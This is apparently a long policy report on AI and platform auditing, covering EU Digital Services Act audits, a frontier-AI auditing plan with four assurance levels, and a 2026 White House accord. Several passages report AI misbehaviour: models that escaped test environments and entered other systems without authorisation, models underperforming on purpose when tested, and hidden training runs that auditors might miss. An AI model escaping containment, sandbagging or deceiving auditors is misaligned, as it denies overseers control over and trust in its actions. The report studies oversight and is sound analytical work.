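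The AICPA has since told peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' audits, to look for this kind of problem. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which does not mention Delve, explains that audits with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards if the auditor failed to adapt them to the client. Reviewers often cannot detect this from a single audit, so when they see warning signs, such as implausibly fast audits, they may compare about five audits by different partners at the firm.

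Customers could hardly have made that comparison themselves, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and each customer normally sees only those of its own suppliers. The 494 reports could be compared only because they were leaked. New York's audits, by contrast, were published, so anyone could compare them. An AI assurance scheme could keep security details private and still publish the auditor's name, the product and model version, the dates, the number of tests and the main results. Otherwise, a regulator or professional body would need access to all the reports, because a copied report can look convincing to someone who has only one.

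## Large online platforms in the EU: yearly audits that a regulator can act on

SOC 2 reports go to a supplier's customers, and no regulator routinely reads them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, requires yearly audits of the largest platforms and search engines. The reports go to the European Commission, which can investigate and fine the companies, and the platforms must also publish them. The audits cover many duties, including those concerning recommender systems, which choose what each user sees next, and moderation systems, which find and remove posts. Both rely heavily on AI. Platforms already published data about themselves, but doubts about that data led to calls for someone to verify it, as *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains.

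### What the law requires

The audits apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the services covered, classing ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A service's first audited period begins four months after the Commission notifies it of its designation, and the audit report must be complete within a year of that start, so ChatGPT's first report is due by about December 2027.

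Under Article 37, the platform chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It can audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row. The platform itself checks whether the auditor meets these conditions.

Auditors get much more access than they do in New York. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the detailed rules, requires the platform to give auditors access to its data, algorithms, test environments, staff and premises. If a contractor moderates posts or supplies part of the recommender system, the platform must also help the auditor obtain the contractor's information. The contractor has no duty under this rule, so the platform needs a contract that gives it the right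 to request that information.

The auditor gives a positive, positive with comments, or negative conclusion on each duty. Each conclusion requires "reasonable" assurance, which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor that cannot reach reasonable assurance has to explain why.

Unless the audit result is fully positive, the platform has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. It can refuse a recommendation, but it must give reasons and describe anything else it has done to correct the fault.

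### What the auditors concluded

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, conducted 17 of them. Every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. A year later there were 23 reports, and of the original 19 services, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Temu and the pornography site XNXX should also have published their first reports, but had not done so by December 2025.

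KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second round of audits. KPMG audits some of these platforms, but its counts come from published reports. Nineteen services received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and Stripchat received a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

The overall opinion is a poor guide because one negative conclusion on any duty makes it negative. Only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative, but if a platform had 60 audited duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of a negative overall opinion would be about 98%. A platform that sent some notices late could get the same overall result as one that ignored a serious danger to children. The auditor of Google Play tried to deal with this by adding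 its own grades, which separate "partial compliance" from "not in compliance", and it marked the faults that Google had already corrected (Google, 2025).

The conclusions on particular duties are more informative:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the main factors behind recommendations | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a feed that does not use profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
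| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, and how to challenge the decision | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors were most willing to find fault where they could check a duty against a record, such as whether a notice went out promptly and mentioned the right to complain. It is much harder to judge whether a platform has adequately assessed its recommender system's effect on mental health, and auditors mostly added comments on that question.

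Between 13% and 25% of conclusions on recommender transparency were negative in the first round of audits, and none were in the second. Auditors still complained that platforms said too little about how they weighted different factors. For example, a platform might tell users that it considers likes and viewing time without saying that viewing time counts for far more. No platform had internal controls good enough for auditors to rely on them alone, so auditors also had to examine compliance directly.

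The third round of reports was still coming out on 1 December 2026, when *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the first of them. The article does not count the audit opinions. Risks from generative AI now appear throughout the platforms' own assessments. Google, for instance, added the risk of people forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

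### Why auditors withheld conclusions

Zalando's auditor sometimes gave no conclusion because it had too little evidence. When auditors of social media platforms did so, the usual reason was that the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They were following advice from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO.

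The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. He cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law permits this practice. But the Commission had not formally objected to it by December 2025.

The auditors' argument is not very persuasive, because any auditor may lack evidence that someone else has, and reasonable assurance allows for some uncertainty. Declining to give a conclusion also removes the independent check from the platforms and duties that worry the regulator most. Even an auditor that feels unable to give a conclusion could publish what it tested and found.

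Auditors also treat investigations inconsistently. In the second round, X's auditors reached no negative conclusions on individual duties but gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. The regulation does not seem to support X's result, since it bases a negative overall opinion on at least one negative conclusion.

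### X: from criterion to reply

In X's first audit, according to Albert's account, the auditor criticised X as the owner of a recommender system, using a criterion from Article 34. That article requires a platform to consider how its recommender, moderation and advertising systems and its use of data influence systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. Under the delegated regulation, the auditor must examine how the platform assessed each of these factors and whether it did so appropriately.

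X's auditor, FTI Consulting, found basic gaps in all of these areas. X said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but failed to produce it. FTI also questioned X's treatment of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but limits how widely its systems spread them. X counted the policy only as a safeguard, while FTI expected X to consider the risk of leaving the posts up as well.

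FTI gave negative conclusions on how X assessed and reduced its risks, although the Commission had been investigating those duties since December 2023. No other auditor did so in the first round. But the failures it identified were mainly procedural. FTI had good grounds for saying that X had not properly assessed its recommender system, but that finding is not a measurement of what the system showed people.

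X declined to carry out the recommendations, citing the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. These reasons have some force against a costly redesign, but they hardly explain why X could not write the missing assessment. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the industry advice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

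X's replacement of FTI with BDO was legal, and Albert notes that some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. But BDO did not have to resolve the points FTI had raised. In its published reply to BDO, X (2025) answered one comment, on out-of-court disputes, by noting that the auditor had recommended no measures.

### TikTok: no conclusion, then a preliminary breach

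TikTok's case allows a comparison between an audit and a regulator's investigation of the same duties. Its first auditor gave no conclusion on whether the company had properly assessed and reduced systemic risks. In February 2026, the European Commission said TikTok appeared not to have adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll and its personalised recommender system could harm users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

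On 6 November the Commission added a preliminary finding about "rabbit holes" in TikTok's For You feed. The more a user watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), the Commission thinks TikTok broke Article 34, on assessing risks, and Article 35, on reducing them. TikTok can still contest the findings, and they don't prove the auditor wrong, because it had not given a view.

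*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged TikTok had named some of these problems in its own risk assessments. The Commission objected that TikTok had not analysed them properly or introduced suitable safeguards. An auditor who checked only that the document listed the risk and a safeguard could have missed this.

An auditor could instead set up test accounts that linger on videos about body image and count how many more the feed recommends. The delegated regulation provides for such tests but requires them only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. If a harmful pattern affected one account in 200, a random sample of 100 accounts would miss it about 61% of the time, so the auditor would need to sample vulnerable groups, such as teenagers, separately.

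Auditing compliance with the transparency duties would not have revealed the problem either. No platform received a negative conclusion on those duties in the second round, but a platform can explain its recommendations accurately and offer an alternative feed while its default feed still harms some users.

### Criticisms of the system

The law leaves much open to interpretation, and platforms influence how it is applied, because an auditor must base its criteria on the benchmarks a platform uses to monitor its own compliance. For example, a platform might aim to review 80% of reports about self-harm within three days, and manage 85%. If the auditor accepts this benchmark as sufficient for compliance but thinks it should be stricter, the regulation points to a conclusion of "positive with comments" rather than "negative".

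There is a reasonable case for starting with the platform's benchmarks, because a marketplace and a video service face different risks and no regulator could have written detailed targets for both before the first audits. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts benchmarks among the more useful disclosures in the audit reports, because outsiders can challenge a target once they have seen it. But the auditor should also have to explain why meeting the target satisfies the law.

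Official guidance can give auditors something to cite other than the platform's own target, even when it isn't binding. The Commission published such guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and by the 2026 audit round most companies were comparing their procedures with them.

Auditors' dependence on their clients is harder to fix. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) classify audits by paid contractors as "second-party" and reserve "third-party" for audits by those with no contract with the company. They warn of "audit washing", in which an auditor caters to its client's interests and gives the client undeserved credibility. They want researchers, journalists and civil society groups to have enough access to conduct their own audits.

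The many negative conclusions show that paid auditors do criticise their clients, at least over duties that are easy to check, and the law forbids platforms to influence an auditor's methods or conclusions. But auditors still have an incentive to be lenient, because a critical auditor can lose the contract to a more cautious one. Outside researchers don't have that incentive, though they cannot replace a yearly check of every duty. They would be most useful where auditors have withheld a conclusion or relied mainly on documents.

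### What a regulator needs from an audit

Medical device regulators have more control over the private auditors they rely on. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, the authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit of a manufacturer's quality management system. The manufacturer still pays the auditor, but must choose it from firms the regulators have assessed. The regulators also observe some audits.

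All these auditors carry out the same tasks, based on the international standard ISO 13485 and the participating countries' own rules, and grade faults on a common scale. The regulators receive the reports, and the auditor must alert them to the most serious findings within five working days. Each country decides how to use the results. Canada requires the audit for most devices above its lowest risk class. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of most routine inspections but can still inspect a factory when it suspects a problem.

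A manufacturer that changed auditors would therefore face the same tasks and scale. When X changed auditors, it also got a different policy on open investigations, written by the auditors' industry group. A device audit, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, is evidence about management, not the product itself. But the programme's standard extends to suppliers. Davis and colleagues note that supplier audits under ISO 13485 check how components from outside vendors fit into the product.

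The Commission could borrow the common tasks and grades without abolishing private audits. It would also need more than the published reports, which, according to Albert, are generally vague about methods and evidence. The DSA allows it to require information from auditors about a suspected infringement, so it can ask for their working papers, which record what they tested and found. It needs people who can tell from these papers whether 100 test accounts were enough or whether an auditor chose the wrong ones. The Commission's European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency specialises in this kind of work.

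The European Commission can also order a platform to change its practices, accept binding commitments from it, or fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, though for breaching transparency duties, not for the risk management failures that FTI had reported. New York City, by contrast, relied on complaints and seldom looked for violations itself.

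It is unclear how much the audits contribute to these decisions. The Commission opened many of its investigations in the first half of 2024, before any platform had published an audit, so the published audits cannot have prompted them. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information by January 2026, 15 of which led to investigations, but the count does not show whether an audit prompted any of them. The regulation describes audits as one source of information among several.

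Pornhub's latest audit gives the Commission an unusually clear finding to act on. FTI, which audits Pornhub too, found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy, and FTI rejected that reasoning. An auditor can do little more, so if Pornhub keeps refusing, the Commission will have to decide whether the site's reasons are good enough and, if not, order it to change.

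## Developers of the most capable models: outside audits and the White House Accord

The EU's largest platforms must hire an auditor every year, but the companies that train the most capable AI models have mostly decided for themselves whether to admit one and how much access to give. Two initiatives in 2026 would change this. In January, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing*, a plan for auditing these companies. In September, six companies signed a two-page accord with the White House, promising to hire outside auditors. The plan is much more specific than the accord, so comparing the two helps show how much the companies have promised.

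### Auditing the company as well as its models

The plan applies to developers whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best available. It covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, behaviour the developer did not intend, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harm from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practice with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

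Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a sound test of one model can still mislead. A developer has many models at once, including unreleased research versions, versions made for a single customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could be right about the public chatbot but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. A developer might also protect its paid interface well but neglect the servers that hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the public product's safeguards.

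Events later in the year support this view. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents during testing. An audit confined to finished products could have missed all of these. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised cybersecurity concerns, and been ignored, months before the company's hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If that is right, an auditor would have had to interview staff or read internal messages to find the problem.

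The plan therefore has auditors examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models and software. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a great deal of computing. If a company cannot explain what its machines were used for, it may have a model the auditor doesn't know about, or it may not keep good track of its own operations.

Some of the co-authors work for organisations that could gain business from the audits. These include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models, and the start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate. However, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with the whole plan.

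### Four levels of assurance

The table sets out the plan's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the dates were possible if companies and funders invested enough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What it still takes on trust | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, from outside, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents; some key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | Already |
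| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing, incidents and decisions; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of all models; training data; relevant internal messages; any decision or process it chooses | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
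| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | That nobody has invented an unknown way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a developer says that its newest model refuses nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks. At AAL-1, the auditor would spend a few weeks sending the model such requests, and could report finding no evidence of a serious failure. At AAL-2, the auditor would also rerun some of the developer's own tests, read the records of the decision to release the model, and check that customers were getting the model it had tested. It would still have to assume that the developer had no undisclosed model without those safeguards. An AAL-3 auditor would compare the company's computing use with its reported training runs, which should expose a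 large hidden run. AAL-4 is meant to catch even fairly small hidden runs at a company trying hard to conceal them.

The two highest levels were not feasible when the plan came out. Part of the difficulty is inherent in ruling out deception, which requires an auditor to know that nothing important is missing from what it was shown. Yet an employee could switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. They suggest AAL-4 could be used to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, where neither side would take the other's word.

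An audit's level describes how deeply the auditor examined a company, but buyers could easily mistake it for a grade. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards were very poor, and a company with a favourable AAL-1 report might be no better. The plan also allows a company to fix faults before the report is published. That is good for safety, but the report should list what the company had to fix, because a company that needed 30 repairs is probably a riskier choice than one that needed two.

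### What outside assessors have seen so far

At the end of 2025, the best outside assessments of leading developers reached AAL-1. One of the plan's examples is METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model deliberately undermines the people who use or oversee it. METR could examine the company's own written argument, which gave it more information than testing the public product would have. But by the plan's definition, an assessor at AAL-1 takes the company's statements largely at face value. METR could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but an assessment at that level could not establish whether staff did what the documents described or whether Anthropic had other systems it had not mentioned. Three of METR's staff co-wrote the plan, so its rating of METR's review is not entirely independent.

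Government bodies have sometimes had more access. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then corrected. A few of these collaborations gave testers internal documents or the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). But access to a model's inner workings remained very limited. Most assessments also covered a system at only one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without inviting any testers back.

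Developers have good reason to be careful, because an auditor's laptop is one more place from which somebody could steal a model. The plan borrows some remedies from company takeovers, in which a small team reads a rival's secrets in a closed room and stays out of any decision where that knowledge would be an advantage. Anthropic and the UK institute have also tried software that lets a tester examine a model without holding a copy of it or revealing the test to the developer. So far it has worked only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

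A developer that sees the test questions can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a good score would then mean very little. Some models may also perform worse on purpose when they detect that they are being tested for dangerous abilities. At AAL-2, the auditor would look for this using its access to the model's inner workings.

### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check more often the things that change faster. An auditor would examine governance and security once or twice a year, conduct a separate review after a major training run, release or serious incident, and use software to continuously monitor the model's behavior for changes. The auditor would list the conditions each finding depended on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If one of these changed, the finding would lapse or be downgraded until someone reviewed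 it.

Some arrangement like this seems unavoidable. At the 2024 pace of releases, a three-month AAL-2 audit that began on the day a model was released would finish about 20 days before the next release. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an approved organisation must apply to amend its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. But airlines and aircraft makers change slowly, and financial auditors have thresholds for which errors matter. Nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI model should cancel a finding. The expiry rule would have no effect if the threshold were too high, and every adjustment to a filter would trigger a review if it were too low.

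Customers would also need to know when a finding had lapsed. The plan suggests a public tracker that lists each developer's policies, its lead auditor and the latest conclusions. A vendor could check it before accepting a new model version.

### Safeguards for independence

Under the plan, a developer's internal audit team would not count as independent, however well it worked. The lead auditor could not directly own shares in the developer, and its fee could not depend on the result. It would keep auditing separate from consulting, disclose its other dealings with the developer, and observe a waiting period before staff moved between the two. It would also choose its own tests and measures. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors may.

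These rules are harder to apply in a small field, where many of the people who understand the most capable models have worked for the companies that make them and still own shares. The plan would let recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit that somebody else leads. This is a sensible compromise as long as the leader does more than sign the audit.

Dependence on a few clients is a worse problem. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House Accord, and charged them equal fees, would get nearly 17% of its income from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15% and 11 to get below 10%, but there are not many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. It would be safer for auditors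 to take on other kinds of work, because raising the threshold would not make losing a client any less damaging.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies. Stan (2026) lists the companies in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, with SpaceX in place of xAI.

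| Promise in September | Date announced in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and faults get fixed | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
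| An independent board committee that receives everybody's reports and makes sure that faults get fixed | The companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Apart from the outside auditor, this is close to the division of internal roles in the EU's Code of Practice. The structure is reasonable, and unlike New York's hiring law, it makes someone responsible for seeing that faults are corrected, although that responsibility falls to the company's own board. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

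The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator" but does not define who may audit. A firm that tests models might qualify, and so might an accounting firm that reviews procedures, though each would miss most of what the other found. The accord also sets no level of assurance, so a three-week test of one model and a year-long audit inside the company would apparently both satisfy it. Stan points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

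It is also unclear what standards the auditors will use to judge the companies. The minimum standards are due a month after the auditors are hired, and they are "internal". The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, but until those exist, each auditor may have to judge a company by rules that the company wrote. An auditor that starts in December might be asked to help write the company's rules, and would then be checking its own work.

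The December announcement also makes the auditor's role less clear. In September the auditor was to assess whether the controls worked. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will now hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which is a different job. A firm that monitors the models day by day is operating one of the controls, and somebody else should check whether it does so properly. The wording may just be loose, but the contracts will have to define the role within weeks.

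Mascellino mentions only one recipient of the findings, the board committee, so a regulator, a vendor or a hospital may learn that an audit took place without learning what it found. The platforms' audits under the DSA are often vague, but anyone can read them.

### Criticism from the audit firms

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai warns in particular about evaluators reviewing controls they helped design and customers mistaking a narrow assessment for a general endorsement. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and outside review of the auditors'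 work.

Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI assurance and would gain business from rules that favoured accredited firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to another audit firm, A-LIGN, openly acknowledges the commercial side. It argues that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, who could otherwise be undercut by careless ones. The argument is sound despite the commercial interest, because a superficial audit will usually win on price if buyers cannot tell it from a thorough one.

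Other critics doubt that better auditors would be enough. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. An audit does not make a company liable, and under the accord a developer that ignored its auditor would apparently face no penalty.

### Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing

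Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord and in November called for a law that would go much further. The law outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would require developers to assess their risks, undergo outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. It would also let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

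This would address several weaknesses of the accord. Testing would be compulsory, so a careful company would not take on a burden that its rivals avoided. Evaluators inside the laboratory could see models before release, including the kind that escaped from test environments in 2026. Most importantly, somebody outside the company could act on a bad result. The waiting period would leave enough time for an audit at AAL-1, but hardly enough for a thorough one at AAL-2.

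David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Anthropic has an interest, since it could afford compliance more easily than a new competitor. That is a good reason to apply such a law only to the most capable models, but a weaker reason to reject outside testing, which by the January plan's estimates would cost a leading developer little compared with training a model.

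### Who should audit, and who should pay

Under the accord, the developer hires and pays the auditor. This can start at once because it needs no legislation, firms with some of the skills already exist, and companies are used to sharing secrets under contract with accountants and security testers. The objection is that a developer could replace a critical auditor with a more cautious one, as the platform X could with its own auditor. Auditors of AI developers may also fear losing access to the leading models, because a firm without it soon falls behind in the skills it sells.

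Government institutes don't depend on fees, and their staff can use secret intelligence about weapons or hackers that a private auditor may never see. Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-4 audit probably needs some government involvement. They still prefer mainly private auditors, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI, since the same government might write the rules, enforce them, buy the models for its army and certify that they are safe. An institute can also lose its independence when an administration changes its mind, and Trump has said that AI firms should police themselves.

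The third option is an accredited profession under a standards board. After Enron's collapse, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The plan proposes a similar non-profit body for AI that sets standards, subject to government approval, and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could pay higher salaries than a ministry could. It might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions agree, which is a far better check than reading the first auditor's report. Such a body is needed because a licence alone offers little protection. Delve says that licensed auditors issued the disputed SOC 2 reports.

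Creating such a board with real powers needs legislation, and its standards could take years to revise while models change in months. Developers or auditors might come to dominate it, so the plan would give people from outside both industries a significant share of the seats and let several governments appoint members. Auditors would also need some protection from lawsuits by companies that dislike their findings, but they should still be liable if they are careless.

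Of the three, the supervised profession looks best for routine audits, with government institutes handling the risks that involve state secrets. But setting up a board does not settle who pays for the audits. Brundage and colleagues would require funding for AAL-3 audits to come from somewhere other than the audited company, and they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. All developers could pay a levy to the board, which would then appoint the auditors and hear developers' complaints about them, but developers could not dismiss an auditor themselves.

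Changing the auditor does not make up for weak criteria. Existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy, and few specify what it must achieve. Some people have proposed that governments set the maximum level of risk and leave private bodies to work out how developers can stay below it. That would at least give auditors a standard the company had not written itself.

### What a vendor or employer learns from the audit

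If the developer behind the recruitment tool passed an audit at AAL-2, the vendor could reasonably conclude that the developer had run the tests it described, followed its own rules for releasing the model and, if the audit covered security, taken decent care of the data it received. If the audit summary named the model version and the conditions for expiry, the vendor would also know when to stop relying on the audit.

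The vendor would still know little about the model's risks in hiring. None of the plan's examples of risk concerns a tool that ranks women below equally qualified men, and the auditor would not have the vendor's instructions or the employer's cut-off. The plan leaves out companies that only build on or use other people's models, and it calls for separate assessments of how a system behaves in each high-risk setting. Its access and safeguard provisions are also designed for models whose weights the developer keeps private, so a vendor that builds on a freely downloadable model would get only part of the benefit.

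The vendor may not see the full report. Under the plan, the full report goes to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. A failure that mattered only to recruitment firms could appear in the full report but be considered too minor for the summary, so the vendor should ask the developer directly about such failures.

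## How the audit work should be divided, and what the organisations owe one another

Even a thorough audit of a model developer leaves most of the questions about a recruitment tool unanswered, so somebody has to divide the remaining work among the vendor, the employer and outside auditors. Companies and governments have divided similar work in at least eight ways:

| Case | Who must obtain the audit | Who pays | What the auditor can see | What the auditor examines | Who must act on the result |
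|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | Nobody; the company chose to | AstraZeneca | Staff and documents, but not suppliers' data | Procedures and selected projects | AstraZeneca's managers |
| New York City's hiring law | Employer | Employer or vendor | Selection records, often pooled by the vendor | Impact ratios by sex and race | Nobody, beyond publishing the result |
| EU AI Act (hiring tools, from December 2027) | Vendor, which usually assesses itself | Vendor | Its own product and whatever suppliers provide | Compliance with the Act's requirements | Vendor; national authorities can enforce |
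| English hospitals | Manufacturer and hospital, separately | Each for its own work | The product; the hospital's own wards | Hazards to patients | Each for its own hazards |
| Singapore's pilot | Nobody; participants volunteered | Unclear; some testers probably worked for free | The application, sometimes its inner steps | The quality and safety of its output | Nobody |
| SOC 2 reports | Supplier, if customers insist | Supplier | The supplier's controls, usually not its subcontractors' | Mostly security | Supplier, if customers insist |
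| Large platforms in the EU | Platform | Platform | Data, algorithms, staff and premises | Each legal duty | Platform; the European Commission can enforce |
| White House Accord | Developer, by its own promise | Developer | Not specified | Whether internal controls work | A committee of the developer's board |

### Why the shortest chain does best

None of these arrangements meets all five tests of fitness for purpose. The EU's audits of large platforms come closest, because the auditor has a legal right to evidence, the platform has to answer the auditor's recommendations and a regulator can fine the platform. But they are also the easiest case, because a large platform usually runs its own recommender system, so one company holds most of the evidence and can make most of the corrections.

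In longer supply chains, audits tend not to cover companies that the client lacks the bargaining power to compel, as happened with AstraZeneca's suppliers. New York made employers responsible for audits because it could regulate them, although the vendors had the records. The EU's AI Act goes furthest in requiring suppliers to help the company that must prove compliance, but that part has not taken effect yet.

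Most of the arrangements also handle changes to the software badly. New York and the EU's platform rules require a new audit every year, whether or not the software has changed. The AI Act and the English hospital standards require a new assessment when the software changes, which makes more sense, but the organisation that has to reassess may never hear of the change.

Audits rarely combine independent auditors with a fixed standard. New York has outside auditors and a formula but no pass mark, while one of Singapore's testers set a pass mark but nobody had to act on the result. Tests of the whole process are even rarer. Singapore's testers examined complete applications, but they tested the anti-money-laundering assistant without involving a bank and the hiring tool without involving an employer.

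### A review of 58 integration audits

Research on AI auditing has much the same gap. In a review published in August 2026, Davis and colleagues collected 4,259 documents and kept the 58 that examined how the parts of an AI system fit together or how the system fits its surroundings. Of these, about three-quarters used an internal approach to auditing, only a quarter discussed involving outside vendors, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

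Davis and colleagues sort the audits by where a fault could arise. The first place is between components of one system, for example if a recruitment tool garbles the dates in a résumé before sending it to the model. The second is between the system and its users, for example if recruiters misread the scores. The third is between two AI systems, such as a developer's general-purpose model and the vendor's product. The review found the least work on this third connection, which matters most in a value chain. Fewer than 30% of the documents covered general-purpose or generative systems. Those that did usually assessed the model and the product separately, and the companies responsible for each rarely worked together to trace the whole chain.

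Some auditors also reported on a system after measuring only its model. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of tools for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, that used only measures of the model, such as sensitivity. Across the 58 documents, they counted 33 qualities that auditors claimed to assess. Those specific to integration, such as whether the connected parts were compatible, appeared in at most about one in ten documents.

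These figures reflect what researchers write more than what auditors do, because nearly two-thirds of the documents reviewed proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. The searches, mainly of academic databases, ended in November 2024, before Singapore's pilot began and before the White House Accord, so practice may have improved since. Still, the lack of vendor involvement is consistent with AstraZeneca's and New York's experience.

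### Linking three audits

The best-known plan for connecting the different audits comes from *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023). It proposes a governance audit of the company that makes a model, a model audit after initial training but before release, and an application audit of each product built on the model. Many methods already existed for each audit. The paper's main point is that the audits must be coordinated, with each taking the others' results into account.

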